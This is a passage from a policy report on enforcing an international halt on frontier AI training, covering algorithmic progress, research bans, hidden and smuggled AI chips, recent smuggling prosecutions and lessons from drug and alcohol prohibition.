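If the permitted stock of chips also grows, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier even sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a pause between two rival countries, where faster catch-up leaves the other side less time to respond. In a worked example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but letting chips accumulate would probably make a long halt harder to sustain.

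### Sudden jumps

Some improvements arrive all at once, which a yearly average doesn't show. The best-known example is the transformer, a design introduced in 2017 that nearly all large language models now use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. They worry more about jumps like this than about the average rate, because enforcers have plenty of warning when steady progress is making a limit less effective but may have almost none before a jump. A covert project that made such a discovery would also have a strong reason to keep it secret.

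A jump in algorithmic progress also takes away more years under a research ban. At 3x a year, one improvement the size of the transformer uses up 1.8 of the 4.2 years in the first row of the table. If the ban cuts that pace to a third, the same improvement uses up 5.4 of the 12.6 years. A ban that stops nearly all routine research but fails to prevent one big advance could therefore lose much of the time it was meant to gain.

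Scher and colleagues also mention approaches to AI that differ from today's deep learning and would probably need much less computing power. If one of these approaches worked, limits on FLOP and chips would do little to restrict it.

### Does progress need big computers?

These rates come from years in which companies were building bigger and bigger data centres. A halt would stop that expansion, and there is a serious argument that this would also stop much of the progress in algorithms.

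*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help large models far more than small ones: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI recounts, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the gain is more than 20,000-fold, though the largest experiments used only 10^18 FLOP. If the paper is right, progress depended mostly on training larger models, which a halt forbids, and not on a stream of new ideas every year.

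In a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a survey of past innovations and some small tests. He and his colleagues added three improvements that work at any scale to a small copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and together they cut the compute needed by about 3.5x. Improvements that only help at large scale, above all the transformer, gave 10x to 50x or more, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on weaker chips than Meta's, with less than a tenth of the chip-hours Meta used for a comparable model, but the methods that helped DeepSeek most also work best at scale.

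MIRI's evidence seems to contradict this. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then worked out from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop. Researchers with no more than eight H100s could still have developed about half of them. By MIRI's reading of the same data, the draft's limits on chips would have blocked only about a third, because the rest needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the most that the draft lets anyone hold without registration.

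The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Barnett counts innovations equally and looks at how much compute it took to invent them, whereas Josephson weighs them by how much they helped. The transformer is on Barnett's list, and its inventors used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in 28 hours. It became so valuable because others later trained enormous models with it. A small hidden team could therefore have the next big idea, but it might struggle to tell that idea apart from its failures. Epoch AI cites one of the engineers behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5, who says that many innovations look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones.

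Barnett's figures probably understate the computing that research requires, because published papers rarely report failed experiments and later teams often did the large-scale testing of an innovation. The FLOP used per innovation was also growing about 2.5x a year. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers used large clusters because they had them. With fewer chips, they would run smaller experiments and give up on bad ideas sooner, and they might look for methods suited to small computers.

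*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods help only if training runs keep growing, so capability stops improving soon after compute stops growing. It also allows that researchers might get steadily better at using small runs during a long compute shortage, as some university labs already do. Better data can also make up for scarce compute. Epoch AI suspects that data explains most of the recent gains, and notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

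A ceiling on training would probably slow algorithmic progress even if research stayed legal, but there is too little evidence to say by how much. It would be rash to plan for a twenty-year halt on the assumption that this progress will stop by itself.

### What a research ban could achieve

Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research for any halt longer than a few months. A ban on research works better when progress depends on fewer people. One member of MIRI's governance team offers a gut estimate that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress would fall to about a third of its present rate. Nobody has a better estimate. Measured logarithmically, that would slow algorithmic progress from 3x a year to about 1.44x.

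The effect on a covert project would be large. The run of 10^26 FLOP priced earlier at 32,000 chips and $1 billion would, after five years of progress at 3x, take about 130 chips and $4 million. With the ban it would still take about 5,100 chips and $160 million. After ten years, however, even the ban leaves a project of about 820 chips and $26 million, which is within reach of many companies and some criminal groups. (This assumes that chip prices stay the same and that the cheat knows the latest methods. Hidden chips also wear out.)

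For the example capability to stay above the ceiling for twenty years, the requirement could fall by no more than 1.26x a year. The ban would have to prevent nearly 80% of progress if the natural pace is 3x a year, or 90% if it is 10x, as Epoch AI guesses. Stopping 500 people wouldn't be enough in either case unless ending large training runs also prevented much of the progress. If too little progress were prevented, enforcers would have to keep lowering the limits.

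The ban doesn't have to stop every discovery, however, because a discovery helps only cheats who hear of it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach a given capability, and that much of what the best ones know spreads slowly. At 3x a year, a 61x gap equals almost four years of algorithmic progress. A state that is home to a leading AI company would already have those methods when a halt began, while a smuggler's customer would have only public ones. Hiring researchers who know the methods would close some of that gap, which is one reason the draft has enforcers keep track of researchers.

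Under the draft, inspectors would also check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only approved methods. A team could try a new idea on a few chips at home but couldn't test it at scale in a registered data centre without giving itself away. The larger test would need hidden chips, and more of them than the first trial. If large tests matter as much as Josephson believes, this rule may slow a covert project more than the ban on research does.

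### AI systems as research assistants

A ban aimed at a few hundred or a few thousand people works only while research needs those people. The MIRI draft lets existing models keep running, and a cheat could use them for research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research. If AI systems fully replaced experts whose removal had cut the rate of progress to a third, the 12.6 years in the table would shrink back to 4.2.

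Most research on automating AI research is about the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the software behind AI and each improvement speeds up the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the productivity gains so far are too small to cause one, but that newer systems are probably getting close. A covert project could benefit from automation long before an explosion, since it only has to make up for the staff it can't recruit.

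The main reason to expect less is that research takes chips as well as thought. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can substitute for computing power. In the version of its model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour is a very poor substitute, so even a thousand extra assistants would achieve little without chips to run their experiments. The shortage of chips matters less if small experiments are a good enough guide to large ones. The companies' data don't show whether they are, and Josephson and Barnett disagree on the same question.

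Epoch AI leans towards a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automating AI research. That estimate is for companies with huge data centres. A covert project would have far fewer chips, and would have to divide them between its AI assistants, its experiments and the forbidden training run. The assistants would need the smallest share, since a finished model takes few chips to run.

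How much AI can help cheats with research depends mainly on when the halt begins. If it begins before AI can do much research, cheats would have only weak help for as long as the halt holds. If it begins later, governments can't remove the capability, because the weights of even a very large model fit on an ordinary hard drive and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that enforcers would then have to monitor the models that chips run as well as those they train, even in the small clusters that the MIRI draft leaves alone.

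## The supply of unregistered chips and the smuggling trade

Better methods are little use to a covert project without chips to run them on. Some chips would already be out of the enforcers' sight when a halt began, and smugglers would try to add more. The hidden stock works like a bank account. The opening balance is the number of chips that people hid beforehand, smuggling adds to it, and wear and discovery reduce it. If a share w of the stock fails each year, enforcers find a share d, and m new chips arrive, then

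stock next year = stock this year × (1 − w − d) + m

In the long run the stock settles at m / (w + d), whatever its initial size. If smugglers bring in 5,000 chips a year, while 10% of the stock fails and enforcers find another 10% each year, the stock settles at 25,000. But a large initial stock takes a long time to shrink to that level. With the same invented figures, a stock that started at 500,000 chips would still hold about 76,000 after ten years.

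### How many chips would be hidden at the start

A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape registration under the draft agreement, but says nobody really knows.

The AI Futures Project's supplement to Plan A on covert projects estimates that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research, says that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

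The two estimates overlap when both are expressed as numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. A share of 0.1% to 1.4% of that is 22,000 to about 310,000, well inside MIRI's range. Plan A projects a stock of 200 million by the start of 2029, and the same share of that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. A halt that begins then, rather than three years earlier, could therefore start with nine times as many hidden chips, even if nobody gets better at hiding them.

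The next table shows how long a hidden stock of chips would take to finish a forbidden training run, assuming, as before, that an H100 sustains 40% of its rated peak.

| Hidden stock, in H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 2.8 million | 1 day | 10 days |

At the low end of MIRI's range, a cheater would need most of a year to complete one training run of 10^26 FLOP, and at the high end less than a week. A real project would take longer, because the table assumes that one owner holds the whole stock, connects it all together and uses none of it for experiments. Completing one large run is also not the same as building a superintelligence. AI Futures Project expects even a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents to progress slowly.

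### Wear against better algorithms

A MIRI researcher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall during a halt, as chips break or enforcers find them. That may well be right, but the remaining chips become more useful each year as AI methods improve.

If 10% of the hidden chips fail each year, nobody replaces them and enforcers find none, 35% are left after ten years. If a research ban also holds algorithmic progress to the 1.44x a year worked out earlier, each surviving chip can then do the work of 39 at the start. Together, the survivors can do about 14 times as much as the original stock could at the start. A cheat who began with 10,000 H100s would have about 3,500 left, which could train a model in three weeks that would have taken the full stock 290 days at the start.

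Even if 20% of the chips fail each year, the stock's effective power grows fourfold in ten years. If 5% fail, it grows 23-fold. To keep it level, 31% of the chips would have to fail or be found each year. If 10% failed, enforcers would have to find the other 21% every year for as long as the halt lasted. Without the research ban, each chip's effective power would triple every year, and the stock would have to shrink by two thirds annually to offset that.

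The following table starts with 100,000 hidden H100s and keeps the 10% failure rate and the ban.

| New chips smuggled in each year | Share of stock that enforcers find each year | Chips after ten years | Equivalent number using the original methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35,000 | 1.4 million |
| None | 10% | 11,000 | 420,000 |
| None | 21% | 2,400 | 95,000 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 33,000 | 1.3 million |
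| 20,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 3.9 million |

Even a small flow of new chips undoes much of the enforcers' work. An inflow of 5,000 a year, one twentieth of the opening stock, leaves the cheat with three times as many chips as in the second row.

There is little evidence on how quickly AI chips fail, and MIRI's researcher knew of no good estimates. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives one indication. Over 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times. At that rate, a year's faults would equal about 8% of the number of chips, close to the 10% assumed here. Technicians can repair some faults, so permanent losses would be lower, at least while the chips are young.

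The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that earlier generations of AI chips stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. But companies stop using old chips for frontier work largely because better ones have come out, not because the old ones have broken. A cheat who couldn't buy replacements would keep using the old chips. Chips hardly wear when switched off, so a cheat could also store them and wait for better methods.

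Waiting helps a project only if it learns of those methods. A member of the AI Futures Project argued that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't, and said this is why Plan A holds back research while letting the open stock of chips grow.

### How many chips smugglers move today

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of what smugglers could do in a halt. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found limited smuggling but warned that it might grow because Chinese demand was rising.

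Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000, three times the estimate for 2024. The number of smuggled chips rose less between those years, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers had switched to newer, more powerful models.

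Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to lawful buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for doubtful allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one probably sells, and got 700,000.

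The least certain part of Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The dealers' sales are also uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers claimed to have a total of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though CNAS (2025) calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

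Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

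Even the low estimates matter for a halt. Epoch AI's median is larger than the top of MIRI's guess for hidden chips, and much larger than the top of AI Futures Project's range, which is 1.4% of world computing power. Smuggled chips may not be hidden from the Chinese government, which could register them if it joined a halt in good faith. But American officials have no complete list to check the register against. If Beijing left out a tenth of the 660,000, it would keep 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 44 days.

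Many buyers are small. Reporters for the *New York Times* heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time and one for 2,000, and the *Wall Street Journal* found sellers with a few dozen. A buyer with 300 H100s would need 26 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only about three months to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24. Anyone attempting the larger run would have to gather chips from many dealers, which a government could do more easily than a private group.

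The supply side is more concentrated. Of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases, about nine tenths come from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) puts its purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The company denies diverting chips to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went there.

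### Prices on the black market

Buyers of smuggled chips pay surprisingly little extra. According to Epoch AI, resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips with a list price of about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, the price rose from $180 million to $230 million, a premium of 28%.

Premiums like these wouldn't stop a state from cheating. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, which cost about $1 billion at legal prices and would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion at today's illegal prices. The premiums do make smuggling worthwhile, because a dealer who sells a $50 million shipment for $100 million has $50 million to cover costs, risk and profit.

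Smuggling also responds quickly to changes in the law. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. When the government lifted the restriction, black-market demand seemed to fall, although China then limited imports of the H20.

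### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors have brought several chip-smuggling cases in the past two years. The amounts below are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, and one defendant's plea doesn't settle the case against the others.

| Case | Amount | Charges became public | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men linked to Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted to China | March 2026 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
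| Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | October 2026 | Arrested, no verdict |
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,776 H100s | December 2025 | Guilty plea |
| Nine people in Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers | August 2026 | Indicted by Taiwanese prosecutors |

Super Micro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors say that Wally Liaw (a co-founder, senior vice president and board member) and Steven Chang (a sales manager in Taiwan) had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro isn't a defendant and says it has cooperated with the investigation, AP reported. The $510 million covers only servers that prosecutors explicitly allege reached China, and Epoch AI reads the indictment as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion in servers did. If the mix of chips was the same throughout, $510 million bought about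 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The third man, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement dated 12 November and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. His sentencing is scheduled for September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw, who denies the charges, is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large.

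The smaller Lui case gives a clearer idea of prices. NDTV Profit reported one order of 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million. A server usually holds eight of these chips, so each cost around $35,000. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in eleven months. Lui faces more than 20 years in prison if convicted on every count.

The guilty plea in the Houston case is firmer evidence because it concerns chips believed to have reached China. The case is part of Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025. As The Wire China points out, President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell its more advanced H200 to China.

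These cases took a long time to surface. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but he wasn't arrested until October 2026. Prosecutors date the Super Micro orders to 2024 and 2025 and filed charges in March 2026. Officials may suspect a scheme well before the public hears of it. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department had stopped some Super Micro shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment. Inspections didn't resolve the matter quickly. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers deceived Super Micro's own inspectors in August 2025 and prepared to mislead Commerce Department inspectors in December.

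A two-year delay in catching smugglers is tolerable if the aim is to punish them and discourage others. During a halt, it could be too long, because a buyer with 10,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, and the police might find the chips only after the model exists. Catching a smuggler late can still expose earlier shipments and lead inspectors to chips that the buyer is still using.

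### The current licensing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 for controls on all sensitive products, including chips. The Super Micro orders alone were worth thirteen times that budget.

In 2026, BIS loosened its rules for China and tightened them for other countries. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export the H200 and weaker chips to China. Among other conditions, a seller may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers. Legal sales could draw buyers away from smugglers, but they also enlarge the stock that inspectors would have to account for at the start of a halt.

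The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement now applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. US-headquartered firms are largely exempt in the first five countries if they report their shipments.

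Singapore shows why regulators worry about intermediate countries. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destination without entering the country, so the gap is not in itself evidence of smuggling. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said most reported smuggling cases of the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. Malaysia had already begun in July 2025 to require permits for American AI chips in transit, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

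The November rule also covers renting. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could legally use them over the internet, in data centres abroad. Now an exporter needs a licence if a data centre will provide these companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s by the calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threshold is far too high for a halt, because a tenant with 750 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. The draft requires registration at 16 H100s.

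### What would change under a global halt

Smugglers today begin by buying chips lawfully, which they can do in many countries. They usually break the law by concealing information or by sending the chips somewhere prohibited. A global halt would remove most of that lawful market. Anyone assembling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to register them, wherever they were, and enforcers could compare each sale with the chips on site. Smugglers might still get around the system through countries that refused to join.

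Factories are the easiest place to start counting chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors used in AI hardware. MIRI's researchers think that only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process that most AI chips need. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory these chips also need. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could install cameras and count components at each stage of production. The main complication is China's growing chip industry, because inspectors would need the same access there from a government that might itself want to cheat.

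If chip factories kept running, monitoring would have to be very accurate. Suppose they made 10 million H100-equivalents a year for permitted uses. If only one chip in a thousand went missing, the hidden stock would grow by 10,000 a year, twice the smaller flow in the earlier table. Only closing the factories would stop such leaks completely.

The other large change would be inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Dealers there can advertise, which is how reporters and researchers found so many of them. If China joined a halt and enforced it, the open market would close, and both buyers and investigators would have trouble finding sellers. Epoch AI's estimate of resale depends on dealers selling openly, and no such estimate would be possible if the trade were fully hidden.

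There would also be fewer buyers. One broker sold $120 million of chips to a Chinese electrical appliance maker that probably wasn't trying to build a superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, such a company could run existing models on registered chips, so it would have little reason to pay a smuggler. The remaining buyers would be those who wanted to do what the halt forbids, and they might pay far more.

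A critic of the MIRI draft suggested that drug cartels could be among the cheaters. Cartels have money and experience in evading governments, and the critic expected that they could draw on unemployed AI researchers and a glut of useless chips. One of the drafters replied that the chips wouldn't be useless, since owners could keep using them legally under monitoring. The drafter also thought that few people have the necessary skills and that most of those would face strong social pressure to refuse. A cartel would probably have more trouble recruiting researchers than getting chips.

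Higher prices would keep out poorer cheats for a while. If the illegal price rose to ten times the legal one, the chips for the 10^26 run would cost about $10 billion, which a large state could afford but most companies couldn't. But with algorithmic progress at 1.44x a year, the number of chips needed would fall tenfold in a little over six years, bringing the cost down to about $1 billion. At 3x a year, that would take about two years.

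## What alcohol, drug and CFC bans show about black markets over time

Nobody knows whether the price of illegal chips would rise tenfold in a halt. Smugglers' prices depend on the costs that a ban creates, which economists have studied most closely in the market for illegal drugs. The record of drug, alcohol and refrigerant bans also covers many years, so it gives some idea of what happens once sellers have had time to adapt.

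### Why banned goods cost more

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued in *Risks and Prices* (1986) that drug dealers want to make money, so they pass on to customers every cost the police impose on them. Caulkins and Reuter illustrate this with simple figures in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010). If the police always seize a third of all drugs, suppliers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram customers receive, and the price has to cover the lost half-kilogram. Dealers also charge for the risk of prison. A dealer who would want $500,000 to serve a prison term, and has a 50% chance of getting one, will want an extra $250,000 for doing the job.

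These charges can be far larger than the cost of the good. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of American cocaine prices in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1% of what users paid. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24%, and for the risk of violence another 33%. Smuggling a kilogram of cocaine added about $13,500 to its price, while a courier company would carry a kilogram of something legal from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50.

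### The Becker, Murphy and Grossman model

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turn this reasoning into a formula. Many sellers compete, and each unit costs c to produce. A seller also spends A per unit on avoiding the police. With probability q, the police catch the seller, confiscate the unit and impose a penalty worth F. Since customers receive only the share 1 − q of all units, they have to pay for the confiscated ones too. Competition brings the price to

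P = (c + A + qF) / (1 − q)

Suppose a good costs 10 to make and sells for 10 while it is legal. After a ban, sellers spend 6 per unit on avoidance, the police catch 20% of units, and the penalty is worth 80 for each unit caught. The price rises to 40.

The effect on the trade depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. Suppose customers bought 100 units before the ban and spent 1,000 in total.

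| Elasticity of demand | Units bought at a price of 40 | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50 | 2,000 |
| −1 | 25 | 1,000 |
| −2 | 6 | 250 |

In a competitive market, revenue equals the sellers' costs, so total spending measures the resources that go into the trade. With an elasticity of −0.5, the ban halves purchases but doubles those resources. Of the 2,000 that customers spend, 500 pays for making the 50 units and 1,500 pays for avoiding the police, replacing confiscated goods and compensating sellers for the risk of punishment. If tougher enforcement then pushes the price to 90, customers buy 33 units and spend 3,000. With an elasticity of −2, tougher enforcement reduces both the number of units sold and total spending.

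Becker and colleagues put the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5, although they consider none of the estimates reliable and expect addicts to respond more strongly to price in the long run. They think this weak response to price explains much of why drug enforcement has been so hard. The price of drugs includes compensation for the risk of being caught, so sellers who aren't caught make large profits, which they can use to bribe officials.

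Becker and colleagues also calculate when a ban is worthwhile. With an elasticity of −0.5, the good's harm to society must be more than twice its value to users. People who believe superintelligence could kill everyone will think a halt easily passes this test. The paper's other main conclusion, that a tax usually works better than a ban, doesn't help much here. A tax on large training runs would stop everyone except the richest buyers, who are also the most able to build something dangerous.

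### What forbidden chips might cost

Buyers of smuggled chips would vary a lot in how sensitive they are to price. A modest rise in the illegal price might put off a company that could make do with a permitted model. A covert project that needs a certain number of chips by a certain date would pay almost any price that still left the project worthwhile.

Suppose a state expects to gain $10 billion from a training run whose chips cost $1 billion at legal prices, and ignore other costs and penalties. If enforcement doubles the price of chips, the state spends $2 billion on them, and if the price rises fivefold, it spends $5 billion. Above ten times the legal price, it buys none. Tougher enforcement would therefore seem to earn smugglers more money at first, and to stop this buyer only once the price had risen tenfold. If the gain were $80 billion, the price would have to rise eightyfold.

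The formula suggests that such increases are hard to achieve by punishing smugglers. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, a smuggler spends $6,000 per chip on avoidance, enforcers catch one shipment in ten, and the smuggler would want $18 million to accept the punishment.

| Chips in a shipment | Illegal price per chip | Multiple of the legal price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $240,000 | 8 |
| 100 | $60,000 | 2 |
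| 1,000 | $42,000 | 1.4 |

The price per chip falls as shipments grow because a smuggler risks only one prison term, however many chips are in the shipment. Caulkins and Reuter describe the same effect in the drug trade, where street dealers spread their risk over far fewer grams than importers do, so most of the trade's earnings go to street dealers. This effect may be one reason smuggled chips cost only 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price today. Another is that buying them is legal in China.

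If the punishment were twice as heavy, the price per chip in the largest shipment would rise only from $42,000 to $44,000. Enforcers would have to catch about 83% of shipments to produce a tenfold premium at the original punishment. Even that assumes smugglers fear prison, which they may not if they work for a government.

### Drinking during Prohibition

The United States banned the production and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They found that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when the ban began, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years. Consumption was almost the same immediately after Prohibition as in the ban's last years.

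Illegal suppliers probably needed those first years to get organised. As Becker and colleagues point out, most legal producers left the business, and others who were better at evading or bribing the police took over. Ending the ban made little immediate difference, which suggests that it had lost much of its force by then, although the Depression had also left Americans short of money in 1933.

Later work casts some doubt on the size of the initial fall. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared states' death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, and estimated that national Prohibition reduced these deaths by only about 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One possible explanation it gives is that prices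 didn't rise much because bootleggers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply. Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop, so it is a poor guide to how quickly drinking fell and recovered. The recovery that Miron and Zwiebel found is plausible, but their exact percentages are uncertain.

### How drug markets recover from shocks

The evidence on shorter disruptions is better. In mid-1995, the US government cut the supply of precursor chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared prices, purity, hospital records and arrests before and after. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%.

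The intervention had such a large effect because relatively few distributors handled the precursors. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly done the same after 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia think producers eventually found substitutes.

The next table compares this case with two other disruptions, using purity-adjusted yearly average prices from Caulkins and Reuter. Yearly averages smooth out short peaks, so the methamphetamine figure is well below a tripling.

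| Disruption | Rise in yearly average price | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, United States, 1989–90 | 24% | About 18 months |
| Methamphetamine, United States, 1995 | 59% | 4 months for the price, about 18 for most other measures |
| Heroin, Australia, 2001 | 200% | Price still double its old level in 2003 |

Caulkins and Reuter say that most prices return to normal within a year or two. The Australian shortage was unusually severe and long, and they consider border enforcement the most plausible explanation, though other researchers dispute that. According to some accounts, the breakup of a large smuggling organisation persuaded Asian traffickers to look for easier markets. Australia is also an island, and the traffickers could sell elsewhere. Cheaters would have fewer other places to go in a global AI halt.

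Producers have also adapted to permanent controls on precursors. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) used differences in when American states restricted sales of certain cold medicines, and found that the restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, though fewer laboratories need not mean less of the drug. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of the Czech Republic, found that controls on a market of small producers may have brought in organised and foreign groups, without a clear benefit to public health.

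The world figures look similar. The UN drugs office's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports that methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the number of laboratories that police dismantled fell by 94%. Part of the fall comes from a narrower definition of a laboratory, and the rest from a move to larger sites and to countries with weaker controls. Enforcers who counted only the laboratories they found might have concluded that enforcement was working.

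### Falling prices despite more prisoners

Cocaine became cheaper in the United States as enforcement became harsher, although drug prices should have risen if sellers charge for risk. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Over the same period, the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell to a quarter of its 1985 level. By the late 2000s, American governments were probably spending about $40 billion a year on drug control, three quarters of it on enforcement, and were holding about 500,000 people for drug offences.

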